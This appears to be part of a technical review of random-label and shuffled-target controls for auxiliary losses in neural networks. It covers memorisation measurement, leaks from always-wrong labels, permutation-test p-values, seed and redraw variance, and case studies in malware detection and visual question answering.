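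The head also has its own capacity to fit noise. With 768 features and 100,000 possible labels, it has about 77 million weights, almost as many as the network it is used to measure. The random labels contain about 21 million bits, so the head has ample room to store them once the features distinguish the images. Giving every image its own label made the head even larger and raised its accuracy. With a smaller classifier on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images in 100 classes, a small head could predict the random labels only when the researchers reduced the dataset, while a large head reached 100 per cent accuracy on the full dataset.

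A low reading may therefore mean only that the head is too small. The researchers argue that the reading depends mainly on the network once the head is large enough. As evidence, they trained classifiers of different widths on CIFAR-100 and found that the head's accuracy closely tracked how well the whole network could fit random labels when trained on them directly. But a wider network in these classifiers also passes more features to the head, which gives the head more weights. An earlier experiment, in *Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric* (Becker and Risse, 2024), avoids this problem. Its heads copied the last few layers of the network, and widening the copied layers did not significantly raise the head's accuracy.

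### Does less memorisation mean better generalisation?

Becker and colleagues used the same head to discourage memorisation. They trained it to predict the random labels, while a penalty changed the network's features to make those labels harder to predict. If memorisation causes overfitting, this should raise accuracy on new images.

On ImageNet, the best penalty strength raised test accuracy by 1.5 points to 68.5 per cent, while training accuracy fell. The researchers also ran a control in which every image got a new random label on each pass through the data. This left the head with nothing to memorise but kept the penalty's other effects on training. Test accuracy did not improve, so the original gain seems to come from reduced memorisation.

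On CIFAR-100 the penalty also reduced memorisation, but test accuracy fell even when the penalty was weak, and training accuracy did not change. An image transformer trained on CIFAR-100 showed the same pattern, which suggests that the dataset, not the architecture, is the cause.

Becker and colleagues suggest that memorisation helps when there are too few examples to show a reliable pattern. A new image may then resemble one memorised image more than it fits any rule drawn from the class. In line with this, the penalty improved ImageNet accuracy only when the network trained on a large part of the dataset. On a version of ImageNet with few images in some classes, networks trained with the penalty failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. When the researchers put wrong labels into the training data, where memorising can only hurt, the penalty helped substantially. Part of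 the penalty's harm on CIFAR-100 arose because some test images are near-copies of training images.

The penalty may also move memorisation instead of removing it. When it acted only on the final block of the ImageNet transformer, heads attached to blocks 2 to 6 predicted more random labels than before. A penalty on all 12 blocks prevented this shift but did not improve test accuracy. The 1.5-point gain therefore seems to depend on where the network memorised as well as how much it memorised overall.

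### Can capacity explain why added layers helped?

Measuring capacity is more useful for ruling out an explanation than for confirming one. If a network is far from fitting all the random labels and the new layers do not help it fit more, as with the purely linear layers above, then extra capacity is unlikely to explain any gain on true labels. The layers may still have changed how the network trains.

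If the new layers improve the fit to noise, they gave the network more capacity, but the network may not have used that capacity to fit the real targets. Song and Ye trained small transformers on division in modular arithmetic, which has an exact rule, and timed how long the same models took to memorise an equal amount of random information. Some models had more than enough capacity to memorise the training set but learned the rule without memorising first. This tended to happen when a model could learn the rule faster than it could memorise the noise. Larger models memorised sooner, and many of them memorised the training set before they learned the rule.

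Extra capacity can also help by absorbing errors in the labels. *A new role for circuit expansion for learning in neural networks* (Steinberg, Advani and Sompolinsky, 2020) showed this with a single-layer network that learned a simple rule from examples with some wrong labels. Without extra units, the network could fit about six examples per input before the errors made a perfect fit impossible. Adding hidden units to make the network five times larger raised this limit to about 35. If only a few of the extra units were active at a time, the network also did better on new examples, and it improved further when the researchers deleted those units after training. The result was similar when the extra units received random numbers unrelated to the input. The extra units' weights had fitted the errors, which left the original weights free to follow the rule more closely.

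The improvement alone does not show that the added units learned something useful about the inputs. A random-label test would show that they added capacity, but not whether the improvement came from the larger network representing the rule more accurately. Deleting the units after training does test this, because a gain that survives the deletion cannot depend on what the units compute in the finished network.

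## How should the noise be drawn and the comparison matched?

A random target breaks the link between an example and its true target. Some ways of drawing random targets can also change how often each value occurs, or whether the network can fit the targets at all. These side effects can alter the noise arm's score and are easy to mistake for the effect of the missing information.

### Kinds of noise

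| Target | What it keeps | What it destroys | Can a network fit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent labels, fixed for each example | label frequencies, on average | link to the input | yes, by memorising |
| Independent labels, redrawn on every pass | label frequencies, on average | link to the input and to the individual example | no |
| Shuffled targets | exact frequencies and scale | link to the input | yes, by memorising |
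| Targets shuffled within groups | exact frequencies in each group | link to the input within a group | yes, partly by learning how the groups differ |
| Time series shifted as a whole | frequencies and resemblance between neighbours | alignment with the input | yes, mostly by memorising |
| Hash of the input | one label per distinct input | any link that a network could learn in practice | yes, by memorising |
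| Random function of the input | a learnable link to the input | link to the true target | yes, by learning the function |

A network with enough capacity can memorise random labels if each label stays with its example throughout training, but not if researchers redraw the labels on every pass through the data. Suppose a head gives class k the probability p_k and is trained to minimise the negative log probability of the label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the raw score for class k is p_k − 1 if k is the label and p_k if it is not. With a fixed label, every pass pushes the same score up and the others down. With labels redrawn uniformly from C classes, the average gradient is p_k − 1/C, so the pushes cancel on average once the head gives every class the same probability. The expected loss cannot fall below ln C, which is about 2.3 for ten classes.

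When Becker and colleagues redrew their random labels on every pass, their random-label head's accuracy stayed at about chance. Redrawn labels thus add gradient noise without memorisation, while fixed labels also allow the network to memorise them. The two procedures are identical if a network sees each example only once.

Reshuffling the labels partway through a run does not give an independent second trial. In *Leveraging Random Label Memorization for Unsupervised Pre-Training* (2018), a network that had already trained on one set of random labels memorised later sets much faster.

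Shuffling is especially useful for numerical targets, because it keeps their scale and outliers as well as their frequencies. When one class is much more common than the other, shuffled labels can match most of the true ones. If 90 per cent of examples belong to one class and 10 per cent to the other, the match is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent. The shuffled labels are still uninformative, because an example of either class has the same 90 per cent chance of getting the common label.

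Some researchers restrict the shuffle to preserve more of the labels' original structure. *ReplayLens* (2026), a study of how AI agents use the outcomes of past actions, shuffles training labels only within each of 192 blocks. This preserves differences between blocks, so the comparison with true labels measures only what the labels add within a block. In a block where all the labels are the same, the shuffle changes nothing. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) renames labels instead of moving them, using a random one-to-one mapping of four labels onto themselves for each scenario. Examples in a scenario that shared a label still share one, but a label no longer has the same meaning across scenarios.

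Measurements made over time need more care because neighbouring values usually resemble each other. A full shuffle destroys this resemblance, but a circular shift, which moves the whole series along and wraps the end round to the beginning, keeps nearly all of it. Jia (2026), in *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*, used circular shifts when predicting brain recordings from the internal activations of language models. The noise replaced the predictors, not the targets. Other controls shuffled blocks within a story or used random series whose neighbouring values were as similar to each other as those in the real series. Jia compared the real activations with whichever control did best. The activations often predicted the recordings better than chance, but in two of the datasets only 67 of 432 comparisons met the criterion for beating the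 controls.

A hash function always turns the same input into the same arbitrary-looking number. One bit of this number can serve as a random label, as in the noise arm of the malware detector. Exact duplicates then get the same label, whereas independently drawn labels could contradict each other and make a perfect fit impossible. But changing a single pixel usually changes the hash completely, so if the program hashes images after cropping them at random, the labels change from pass to pass and the network can no longer memorise them. Researchers can also give a whole group of examples one random label, as in tests of probes where every occurrence of a word gets the same label.

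A simple random function, such as a small untrained network with random weights, gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so the network being trained can learn it and predict its output for new examples. This requires using information from the input, and the features that the trained network develops may also help with the main task. Such a target controls for the effect of learning any second function, which may differ greatly from the effect of fitting noise.

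### When wrong labels give the answer away

With ten equally common classes, one random label in ten is correct by chance. It is tempting to redraw these labels until every one is wrong, but each label would then rule out a class. Before we see the label, there are C equally likely classes, which amounts to log₂ C bits of uncertainty. Afterwards C − 1 classes remain. The label has therefore revealed

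log₂ C − log₂(C − 1) = log₂(C/(C − 1)) bits.

A random label that is never the correct one still leaks information about the true label. With two classes it leaks 1 bit, as much as the true label contains. With ten classes it leaks 0.15 bits, about 5 per cent of the information in a true label, which adds up to about 7,600 bits over the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. With 1,000 classes it leaks only 0.0014 bits.

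Networks can learn from this information. *Learning from Complementary Labels* (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2017) showed how to train a classifier using only labels that name a wrong class. *Learning with Multiple Complementary Labels* (Feng, Kaneko and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to several wrong classes per example. If every wrong class is equally likely, label k occurs with probability (1 − P(k))/(C − 1), where P(k) is the probability that k is the true class and C is the number of classes. If the true probabilities for an image are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the forced-wrong labels have probabilities of 0.15, 0.4 and 0.45, so a network that learns to predict them has learned the true ranking in reverse. Its accuracy on true labels would be below chance, which is a useful warning sign.

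In *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) kept the labels that were correct by chance, so their random labels do not have this leak.

A derangement is a shuffle in which no example keeps its own target, but an example can still receive the correct label from another example of the same class. With 10,000 examples divided equally among ten classes, an average of 9.99 per cent of deranged labels are correct, compared with 10 per cent for independent draws, so they leak a negligible amount of information about the true labels. The leak can be large when labels are shuffled within small groups. If there are two classes and researchers pair each example with one from the other class and always swap their labels, every label is wrong and the leak is 1 bit again.

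Numerical noise can also keep information about the true target. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (Marques, Cesar and colleagues, 2026) describes training small language models on rules such as adding two digits and then adding 18. The control instead adds a random number from 1 to 18 to each sum. Larger sums still tend to have larger answers, and the true sum accounts for about a third of the variance in the control's answers over all 81 pairs of digits. This control can help show whether a model learned the constant, but not what it would do with targets unrelated to the sum. For a rule that depends on which digit is larger, the toolkit shuffles the rule's answers among the additions, which also removes the link to the sum.

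When the toolkit scores a model that has already trained on made-up answers, it leaves out any held-out addition for which one of those answers happens to equal the rule's answer. This leaks nothing, because it does not change the training targets.

### A control matched for words and difficulty

Shuffling may not be enough when the possible targets differ from one example to the next. In *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) tested whether one language model can pass coding ability to another through choices unrelated to code. They gave a small model, the teacher, extra training in coding. The teacher then chose between two ordinary words, such as "jacket" and "tie", in prompts where the original model had been almost undecided. A copy of the original model, the student, trained on 5,664 of these choices. The student scored 51.2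 per cent on a coding test, compared with 43.3 per cent for the original model.

A simple shuffle of the teacher's choices can keep how often it picked the first or second option. But each prompt offers its own pair of words, so this shuffle changes how often each word appears. The researchers therefore also built a stricter control, using a program that searched for a set of choices that met three conditions:

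- Each word occurs exactly as often as in the teacher's choices.
- Among prompts on which the original model was about equally undecided, the choices depart from that model's own choices exactly as often as the teacher's do.
- The choices agree with the teacher's on half of the prompts.

The student trained on this control scored 45.9 per cent, 5.3 points below the student trained on the real choices. A student trained on the simple shuffle scored 46.2, and one trained on the original model's own choices scored 46.7. The teacher's choices on particular prompts therefore seem to matter. But all three control students beat the untrained student, by 2.6 to 3.4 points, so roughly 33 to 42 per cent of the 7.9-point gain seems to come from training on these prompts without information from the teacher. The test has only 164 problems, and the 95 per cent interval for the 5.3-point difference runs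 from 1.2 to 9.6, so the small differences between the controls mean little.

The third condition could introduce a mild version of the forced-wrong leak. Suppose the teacher departs from the original model on 30 per cent of prompts. The control must then do so equally often, and if its departures were unrelated to the teacher's, the two would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 per cent of prompts. Forcing agreement down to 50 per cent would make the control disagree with the teacher more often than chance would predict. Any such effect was probably small, since the simple shuffle lacks this condition and gave nearly the same result.

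### A control that makes mismatches familiar

Xiao (2026), in *Wrong Design Intent Is Worse Than Never Conditioning*, trained a language model on programs that draw three-dimensional parts. A header at the top of each program listed features of the part, such as "circle thin". When Xiao gave the model an incomplete program to finish and a header from a different program, the resulting parts had fewer of the intended features. The model might have followed the wrong header, or the mismatch might have disrupted it because headers and programs had always agreed in training.

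To separate these explanations, Xiao trained a control on the same programs but shuffled the headers so that no program kept its own, which made mismatches normal. The noise here replaces part of the input, not a separate target. Each header occurred exactly as often as before, and between 8.8 and 9.7 per cent were still correct by chance. The score was the average share of intended features that appeared in the finished part, with a zero for any program that failed to run. Switching from correct to wrong headers lowered the standard model's score by 0.12 to 0.24 across three training runs, but changed the control's score by less than 0.02 in each. The drop therefore depends on the link between headers and programs that the standard model had learned.

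This reasoning requires a control that can do the task, since a model that always fails cannot get worse. Xiao set a minimum score in advance, requiring the control to reach 0.30 with both correct and wrong headers in at least two of its three runs. The control passed, but one run fell short. With correct headers, the three runs scored 0.27, 0.35 and 0.41, while a model trained without headers averaged 0.41. The control still had room to get worse, since it scored 0.63 with correct headers and 0.62 with wrong ones when only the programs that ran were counted. On the same measure, the standard model dropped from 0.84 to 0.51. These figures are only a rough guide, because the header also affects which programs run.

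The control scored about 0.06 below the model trained without headers, whether its headers were right or wrong, so training on mismatched pairs had evidently made it worse in general. As Xiao acknowledges, the control therefore explains why the standard model responds to a wrong header, but not why the standard model does worse than one trained without headers.

### What has to match across the arms

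Ideally, only the target differs between the noise arm and the true-target arm. Both arms need the same layers on the main path, the same training data in the same order and the same number of steps. The controls in ORION did not meet this requirement because they used a different positional encoding. Stopping each arm when its validation accuracy peaks can also break the match, since the noise arm may peak before it has memorised its targets. Fixing the number of steps and reporting accuracy throughout training is safer.

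The weight on the auxiliary loss is harder to match. If researchers choose the weight that works best with true targets and reuse it for noise, the true-target arm benefits from tuning that the noise arm did not get. If they tune the two separately, the best weight for noise may be close to zero, which effectively removes the extra target. The two comparisons test different things, so both are worth reporting. *Interpretable machine learning predicts Parkinson's disease severity using motion-corrected QSM MRI* (2026) repeats its whole tuning procedure for every shuffle, so the noise has the same opportunity to score well by chance.

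A loss weight has the same effect on real and random targets only if the targets have the same scale. With squared error, the gradient with respect to a prediction is twice its error. If the true targets have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, noise targets with a standard deviation of 10 produce initial gradients about ten times as large. For class labels, the equivalent concern is entropy, the average uncertainty about a label before seeing the input. A 90–10 split between two classes has an entropy of 0.47 bits, while uniformly random labels have 1 bit. Shuffling the true targets or labels across examples preserves both scale and entropy.

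The random labels should also have the same number of classes as the real labels. When Becker and colleagues increased the number of possible random labels, the head's accuracy first fell because a correct guess became less likely, then rose because the head grew.

Even with matched targets, the gradients can differ between the two arms during training. Stephenson and colleagues trained image classifiers on a mixture of true and random labels. Early in training, the gradients from correctly labelled examples added up, while those from randomly labelled examples largely cancelled out because examples with the same random label had no features in common. Late in training, both groups contributed about equally. The effect of a given loss weight can therefore change during training, so it helps to record the size of the auxiliary gradient in the shared layers for both arms.

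The test data should keep their true labels. *When Certificates Fail* (2026) splits the data into training and test sets before shuffling the training labels. When its networks also learn to reconstruct their input, it leaves the reconstruction targets intact, so any change comes from the class labels alone.

The test score must also be able to change. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) disabled parts of a small language model and measured how much its performance dropped. The model already got every answer wrong on an arithmetic test, so its accuracy could not fall further. The probability it gave to the right answer could still change, so that probability was a more useful measure than accuracy.

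The control also needs a check that the network fitted the noise. Rashidi, Bain and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring continuous cognitive traits from limited neuroimaging data*, trained a network to judge from two brain scans which person had scored higher on a test of spatial ability. With shuffled scores, the training loss kept falling while the test loss rose, so the network was memorising the noise. If the training loss had stayed flat, the poor test result could equally have come from failed training. If labels are redrawn on every pass, however, we should expect a flat training loss.

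### How many times to redraw the noise

A single noise run may happen to do well or badly. In a permutation test, researchers therefore train on B different shuffles of the targets and count the number, k, that score at least as well as the true targets. If the targets had no link to the inputs, the true assignment would be just another shuffle, and its score would be equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking. The probability that at most k shuffles do as well is then

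p = (k + 1)/(B + 1).

With n random redraws of the targets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), reached when no redraw does as well as the true targets. The minimum is therefore 0.5 with one redraw, 0.05 with 19, and 0.01 with 99. The five shuffles in *ReplayLens* could reach only 1/6, and the paper presents them as purely descriptive.

Many researchers use k/B instead, which is too low. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows how this produces false positives. With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, a result counts as significant under k/B if at most one shuffle matches or beats it. This happens by chance in 2 out of 21 cases, or 9.5 per cent. The p-value can also be exactly zero, which stays significant after correction for any number of tests. In an example with 30,000 genes and 1,000 shuffles for each, about 30 genes would have a p-value of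 zero even if none had any real effect. The formula with the added ones is exact if all the shuffles are distinct and none repeats the original assignment. If repeats are possible, it is slightly too high, which is safer than being too low.

A large average difference can be weak evidence when scores vary widely from shuffle to shuffle. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) tested whether a probe could distinguish two types of dementia from recordings of brain activity. The probe scored 0.670 with true labels and an average of 0.517 with shuffled ones. But the shuffled scores had a standard deviation of 0.106, so a single shuffle could easily have made the result look convincing. The p-value was 0.099, which is what we would get if nine shuffles out of 100 did at least as well as the true labels.

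Small datasets also limit the number of different shuffles. In *Beyond Perfect Scores* (2026), one image classifier was 79.9 per cent accurate but had a p-value of 0.61, so most shuffles did at least as well. The lowest possible p-value for that task was 0.0083, or one in 120, no matter how many shuffles were drawn.

The shuffle must also keep the labels of related examples together. If a dataset has ten scans from each patient and each patient has one diagnosis, researchers should move all ten labels as a group. Shuffling the scans separately would give conflicting labels to scans from the same patient, which never happens with the true labels. The true labels could then be easier to fit simply because the network recognises the patient.

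The compute needed for each redraw depends on how much of the network has to be retrained. *Excess Separability* (2026) uses a linear probe whose predictions for new labels require only one matrix multiplication, so 1,000 shuffles take seconds on a laptop. In *Beyond Perfect Scores*, the permutation test took almost 11 hours when the whole classifier was retrained, compared with 11 minutes when its features came from a pretrained network. For large models, even 19 redraws may require too much compute.

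An alternative is to run a few noise arms and measure how many standard deviations the true-target score lies above their average. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) does this for models trained on text in shuffled order, because an exact test would require retraining too many models. But a few runs give a poor estimate of the spread. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both arms, a single true-target run must be about 2.6 estimated standard deviations above the average of four noise runs to reach a one-sided p-value of 0.05, compared with 1.6 if we knew the noise distribution exactly.

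### Seeds and noise draws

A random seed fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples. Repeating a run with new seeds but the same random targets shows how much training varies, but not how much the result depends on that particular draw of noise. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) keeps its random labels fixed across seeds, so its reported spread leaves out variation between draws. In the experiments of Stephenson and colleagues, each of ten seeds set both the starting parameters and the random labels, so their spread includes both sources of variation, which cannot be separated.

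Suppose the noise arm has R draws with S fresh seeds for each. If σ_d is the standard deviation between draws and σ_s the standard deviation between seeds, the variance of the average score is

σ_d²/R + σ_s²/(R · S).

Suppose the standard deviations across noise draws and across seeds are both 1 point, and there is time for 20 runs. One draw with 20 seeds gives a standard error of 1.02 points, because extra seeds don't average out the variation between draws. Twenty draws with one seed each reduce it to 0.32. Ten draws with two seeds each give 0.39, but the repeated seeds let you estimate the two kinds of variation separately.

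In a permutation test, only a new shuffle counts as a redraw, so a noise arm with one shuffle and 19 seeds has one redraw. If the true-target score is an average over five seeds, each noise score must be too, because averages vary less than single runs. A test with 19 redraws then takes 100 runs, including the five with true targets.

Zhang, Jing and colleagues repeated their coding experiment with five new sets of prompts, each with its own teacher and matched control, and trained every pair of students with three seeds. The student trained on the teacher's choices beat its control in all 15 comparisons, by an average of 4.8 points. Within a set, the differences varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 1.65 points. Seed variation alone would give the three-seed averages a standard deviation of about 0.95 points across sets, and the observed figure was 0.83. There is therefore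 no sign that the choice of prompts, teacher or control draw added much variation, although five sets are too few to rule it out. The 95 per cent interval for the average difference runs from 1.2 to 8.7 points, mainly because it also allows for a different selection of test problems. Narrowing it would take a longer coding test, since more seeds or redraws would have little effect.

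## When an auxiliary target helps, is it the information in the target?

In malware detection, auxiliary targets helped only when they carried information. But in an experiment on answering questions about photographs, random targets helped as much as true ones. Several other studies don't answer the question, because they either have no random-target arm or have one that differs from the true-target arm in more than the target.

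### Malware detection

The malware detector of Rudd and colleagues gained most from its auxiliary heads when false alarms had to be very rare. At one false alarm per 100,000 harmless files, the network without these heads caught 42.7 per cent of malicious files and the network with all of them caught 73.5 per cent. The standard deviation across five training runs also fell from 7.6 points to 1.4. Each kind of target helped on its own. The detection rate was 64.5 per cent when the only auxiliary target was the number of vendors that flagged a file, 67.7 when it was the descriptive tags and 69.7 when it was the verdicts of nine vendors.

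Neither random bits nor a second copy of the malware label produced a significant gain. The researchers also tried a third uninformative target, the malware label rewritten as −10 or 10 and predicted as a number. This trains the shared layers on two kinds of loss without taking up capacity, but it seemed to make detection worse. The scale of the auxiliary loss may explain the harm. A head that predicts 0 has a squared error of 100, which adds 10 to the total loss after weighting by 0.1, while the main loss is only 0.69 for a network that gives both classes equal probability.

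The random bits were meant to test whether a second target helps by using up spare capacity, but the test was weak, because the network never fitted them. The random head ended up giving every file a probability of 0.5. Its output is

p = σ(w·h + b),

where h is the list of 512 shared features, w and b are the head's parameters, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The gradient that reaches the shared features is λ(p − y)w, where y is the random bit and λ the loss weight. If the output no longer depends on the features, w is close to zero, and so is this gradient. By the end of training, the noise arm was practically the plain network again.

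Memorising the 8.8 million bits would have been hard in any case, since the shared layers have only about 2.8 million weights. Researchers have measured capacities of roughly two to four bits per parameter in some transformers. At that rate, the bits would fill most of the network or not fit at all. Training also lasted only ten passes. A better test of the spare-capacity idea would use fewer files or a larger network, and would check that the head had learned its random bits.

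The control shows that attaching any extra head is not enough. The vendor-count head is the fairest comparison because it also has a single output and a weight of 0.1, and it raised detection by 21.8 points. However, the experiment could have missed a small benefit from noise. If the noise arm varied as much as the plain network, a difference between two sets of five runs would need to be at least about 11 points to be significant.

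An informative target can also fail to help. Rudd and colleagues tried a second way of predicting the vendor count, which added an output for how widely the counts vary around their expected value. The target counts were the same, but detection stayed at 42.7 per cent. So the gain depends on the form of the loss as well as on the information in the target.

### Teaching a network where to look

In visual question answering, a network receives a photograph and a question about it and chooses an answer. Such networks often neglect the photograph and give whichever answer was most common in training for that type of question. The VQA-CPv2 dataset reveals this problem because answer frequencies differ between its training and test sets. For example, "no" is more common than "yes" in the training questions but less common in the test questions.

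HINT and SCR are meant to make networks use the photograph by training them on human judgements of which regions matter. Both measure how sensitive an answer's score is to small changes in each region. HINT penalises the network when its ranking of the regions differs from the human ranking. SCR penalises it when the correct answer is more sensitive to an unimportant region than to an important one, or when a wrong answer is more sensitive to the most influential region than the correct answer is. The extra target is a map of importance scores. Neither method adds layers, so added capacity cannot explain a gain.

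Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, replaced the human scores with random ones. They also tried reversed scores, which mark as important whatever people had marked unimportant. All versions started from a trained UpDn network and continued training on the questions that had human cues. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over five runs, on VQA-CPv2 and on VQAv2, a dataset whose answer frequencies do not change.

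| Importance scores | HINT, VQA-CPv2 | SCR, VQA-CPv2 | HINT, VQAv2 | SCR, VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (UpDn) | 40.1 | 40.1 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| human | 48.2 | 49.1 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| reversed | 48.0 | 49.2 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
| random, redrawn on every pass | 48.1 | 49.2 | 59.4 | 61.5 |

On VQA-CPv2, HINT's accuracy rose by 8.1 points with human scores and 8.0 with random scores. Redrawing the random scores on every pass made no difference, so the gain cannot come from memorising them. The differences between the versions of each method were not statistically significant.

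Shrestha and colleagues also counted the test questions on which two networks were both right or both wrong. Networks trained on human scores overlapped in this way with those trained on random or reversed scores on about 89 to 92 per cent of questions. Each of these networks overlapped with the original one on 81 to 86 per cent. They concluded that the versions do not work in fundamentally different ways. But the networks trained on fixed and redrawn random scores overlapped with each other on 97 per cent, which suggests that the human scores did change which questions the network got right.

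The results by type of question support the same conclusion. With SCR, accuracy on yes-or-no questions was 70.3 per cent with human scores and 74.7 per cent with random scores. On questions whose answer is not yes, no or a number, it was 48.0 per cent with human scores and 45.1 per cent with random scores. These two differences cancel out, so the totals are equal. With HINT, the differences were in the same direction but smaller.

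Most of the gain came from the yes-or-no questions, on which the original network scored only 41.1 per cent. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0 per cent to between 69.6 and 75.9. Shrestha and colleagues infer that the extra loss makes the network rely less on the training frequencies, which helps when the frequencies change and hurts when they do not. Consistent with this, every version lowered accuracy on VQAv2. With human scores, HINT was 3.1 points less accurate there than the original network but 1.8 points more accurate than with random scores, so comparing it only with random scores would have made harmful targets look useful.

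To test the explanation, the researchers replaced the importance scores with a much simpler penalty that pushes the score of every answer towards zero, right or wrong:

L = BCE(P, A) + λ · BCE(P, 0),

where P is the list of predicted scores, A the list of correct ones and BCE the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions. Applying this to a fixed 1 per cent of the training questions gave 48.9 per cent on VQA-CPv2, about as much as HINT and SCR. If an answer is correct with probability q, the score that minimises this loss is q/(1 + λ). A perfectly trained network would therefore lower all its scores in the same proportion and choose the same answers as before. The benefit must come from the way a short period of training disturbs the network.

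The human scores had a small effect on which regions influenced the network's answers. The rank correlation between the network's sensitivity to each region and the human scores was 0.10 for HINT with human scores, 0.05 for HINT with fixed random scores and 0.01 for the original network. But in 70 per cent of the correct answers from HINT with human scores, the region that most influenced the answer was not among the three most relevant ones. For SCR, however, reversed scores produced a higher correlation than human scores.

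### Replies to the random-cue result

Later work found that importance maps can help because they identify the relevant regions. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) added several objectives to the alignment of importance scores. The network also had to answer correctly from the relevant regions alone, and to be uncertain when it received only irrelevant ones. One dataset, CLEVR-XAI, uses computer-generated images, so the relevant regions are known exactly. On a test with changed answer frequencies, the UpDn model scored 36.8 per cent without importance maps, 43.8 with true maps and 33.3 with random ones.

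True maps beat random maps by 10.5 points, but 3.5 of those points came from the random maps lowering accuracy. Only part of the other 7 came from the information in the true maps, because training the network to answer from randomly chosen regions, with no importance maps, also raised its accuracy, to 39.1 per cent. Information about which regions matter therefore added about 4.7 points. With LXMERT, a stronger transformer, true maps beat random ones by 3 points, about 2 of which came from the random maps lowering accuracy.

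The random maps probably did harm because, with a random map, the additional objectives require the network to answer from regions that may not contain the answer and to be uncertain about regions that do.

In the same experiments, the HINT and SCR objectives did not perform significantly better than training without importance maps. Ying and colleagues left out yes-or-no and number questions for one of the three datasets, which removed the main source of the gain that Shrestha and colleagues found.

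The human cues in these experiments may also have been partly noise. The networks receive a list of objects that a detector has found in the photograph, rather than the photograph itself. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that this list contained everything relevant for only 30 per cent of their training questions. The usual procedure, which assigns importance by location, marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, but only 2.6 of them also had the right content. The methods worked better when Reich and Schultz added the missing objects to the training data and matched the cues by content. On test questions with changed frequencies and complete visual information, HINT went from 1.1 points below the network without cues to 1.6 points above it, and VisFIS went from 1.7 points above to 6.3. The comparison is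 with no cues rather than random ones, but the results suggest that faulty cues can make a useful method look no better than noise.

The choice of test also matters. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) examined the VQA-CPv2 questions for which the relevant image regions are known. UpDn answered 14 per cent of them correctly while relying on those regions and 36 per cent correctly without relying on them. Accuracy on such a test is therefore a poor measure of whether a network has learned to use the relevant regions. Reich and Schultz propose a test that keeps the question but changes the object in the network's input, for example from a cat to a dog, so that the correct answer changes too. UpDn scored 16 per cent on this test after ordinary training and 64 per cent after training with complete visual information. A noise arm would be more informative here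 than on VQA-CPv2, because a network could not do well merely by ceasing to rely on how common each answer was.

### Exact states and rotary positions

The table groups the networks by positional encoding because the noise arms of Gokul and Meher used the older, absolute encoding, while the full model used rotary encoding (RoPE). The test programs are longer than the training programs. In Folding, the network predicts which cells of a sheet have holes after a series of folds and a punch. In GridShift, it shifts rows and columns. The figures are percentages of answers that are exactly right, averaged over three seeds.

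| Positional encoding | Extra target | Folding | GridShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| absolute | none | 2.1 | 9.3 |
| absolute | random | 2.1 | 8.1 |
| absolute | true states | 2.6 | 6.3 |
| rotary | none | 65.1 | 57.5 |
| rotary | random | not run | not run |
| rotary | true states | 66.7 | 59.8 |

With absolute encoding, random targets did as well as true ones. This is only weak evidence that the information in the true states doesn't help, because hardly any network with absolute encoding could handle longer programs, and random and true targets will give the same results when neither helps. With rotary encoding, the true states added about 2 points in each task, but there is no random-target control to compare them with.

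The paper is inconsistent about what its controls show. The main text presents them as proof that the network needs the exact states. According to an appendix, however, one control matches the true targets at equal positional encoding, and the controls bound the effect without isolating it. That control rearranges the numbers in each target in a fixed way, which keeps all the information and destroys only the layout. Even with the right encoding, it would test only whether the target's format matters.

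The control for extra training also does not fully match the added training time. It ran for 1.5 times as many steps, but computing the true states and their gradients made training take 2.8 times as long.

The gain of about 2 points is small enough for the choice of statistical test to matter. Gokul and Meher found it significant when they compared answers to the same 1,000 test questions, but this comparison does not account for variation between training runs. Across the three seeds in Folding, the average gain was only 0.8 points, and three seeds were too few to reliably detect a gain smaller than 1 point. In another experiment on Folding, with a single seed, accuracy on harder programs was 9.9 per cent with targets at every step, 10.1 with targets at one step per program and 9.5 with none. If the information in the targets caused a gain, removing most of the targets should remove most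 of the gain.

The best evidence that the information in the true states helps comes from the largest network. With 26 million parameters and rotary encoding, training on the true states raised accuracy on longer Folding programs from 54.6 to 62.8 per cent, with gains in all five seeds. In networks of 3.5 and 11 million parameters, the gain was at most 0.4 points. The gain in the largest network is too big to dismiss as chance, but Gokul and Meher did not run a random-target control at that size. Accuracy without extra targets barely rose between the medium and the large network, possibly because the large one was overfitting its 40,000 training examples. In that case, a random second target might have helped too. All the training for the paper took 40 GPU-hours, so the missing controls would have needed little compute.

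### A second task instead of a noise arm

Attention schema theory proposes that the brain has a simplified model of its own attention, which also helps people understand the attention of others. Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for similar benefits in image classifiers. A transformer computes attention scores, which determine how much each part of the image influences the rest of the computation. The researchers added layers that predict the network's own final attention scores and can also switch individual scores off. In the loss, the prediction had a weight of 0.05 and the classification had a weight of 0.95.

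In the main experiment, the researchers recorded the attention scores of one network, the sender, as it classified images, and made a scrambled copy of each recording. A second network, the receiver, had also learned to classify images. With all but its last block frozen, it then learned to tell genuine recordings from scrambled ones, a task on which guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

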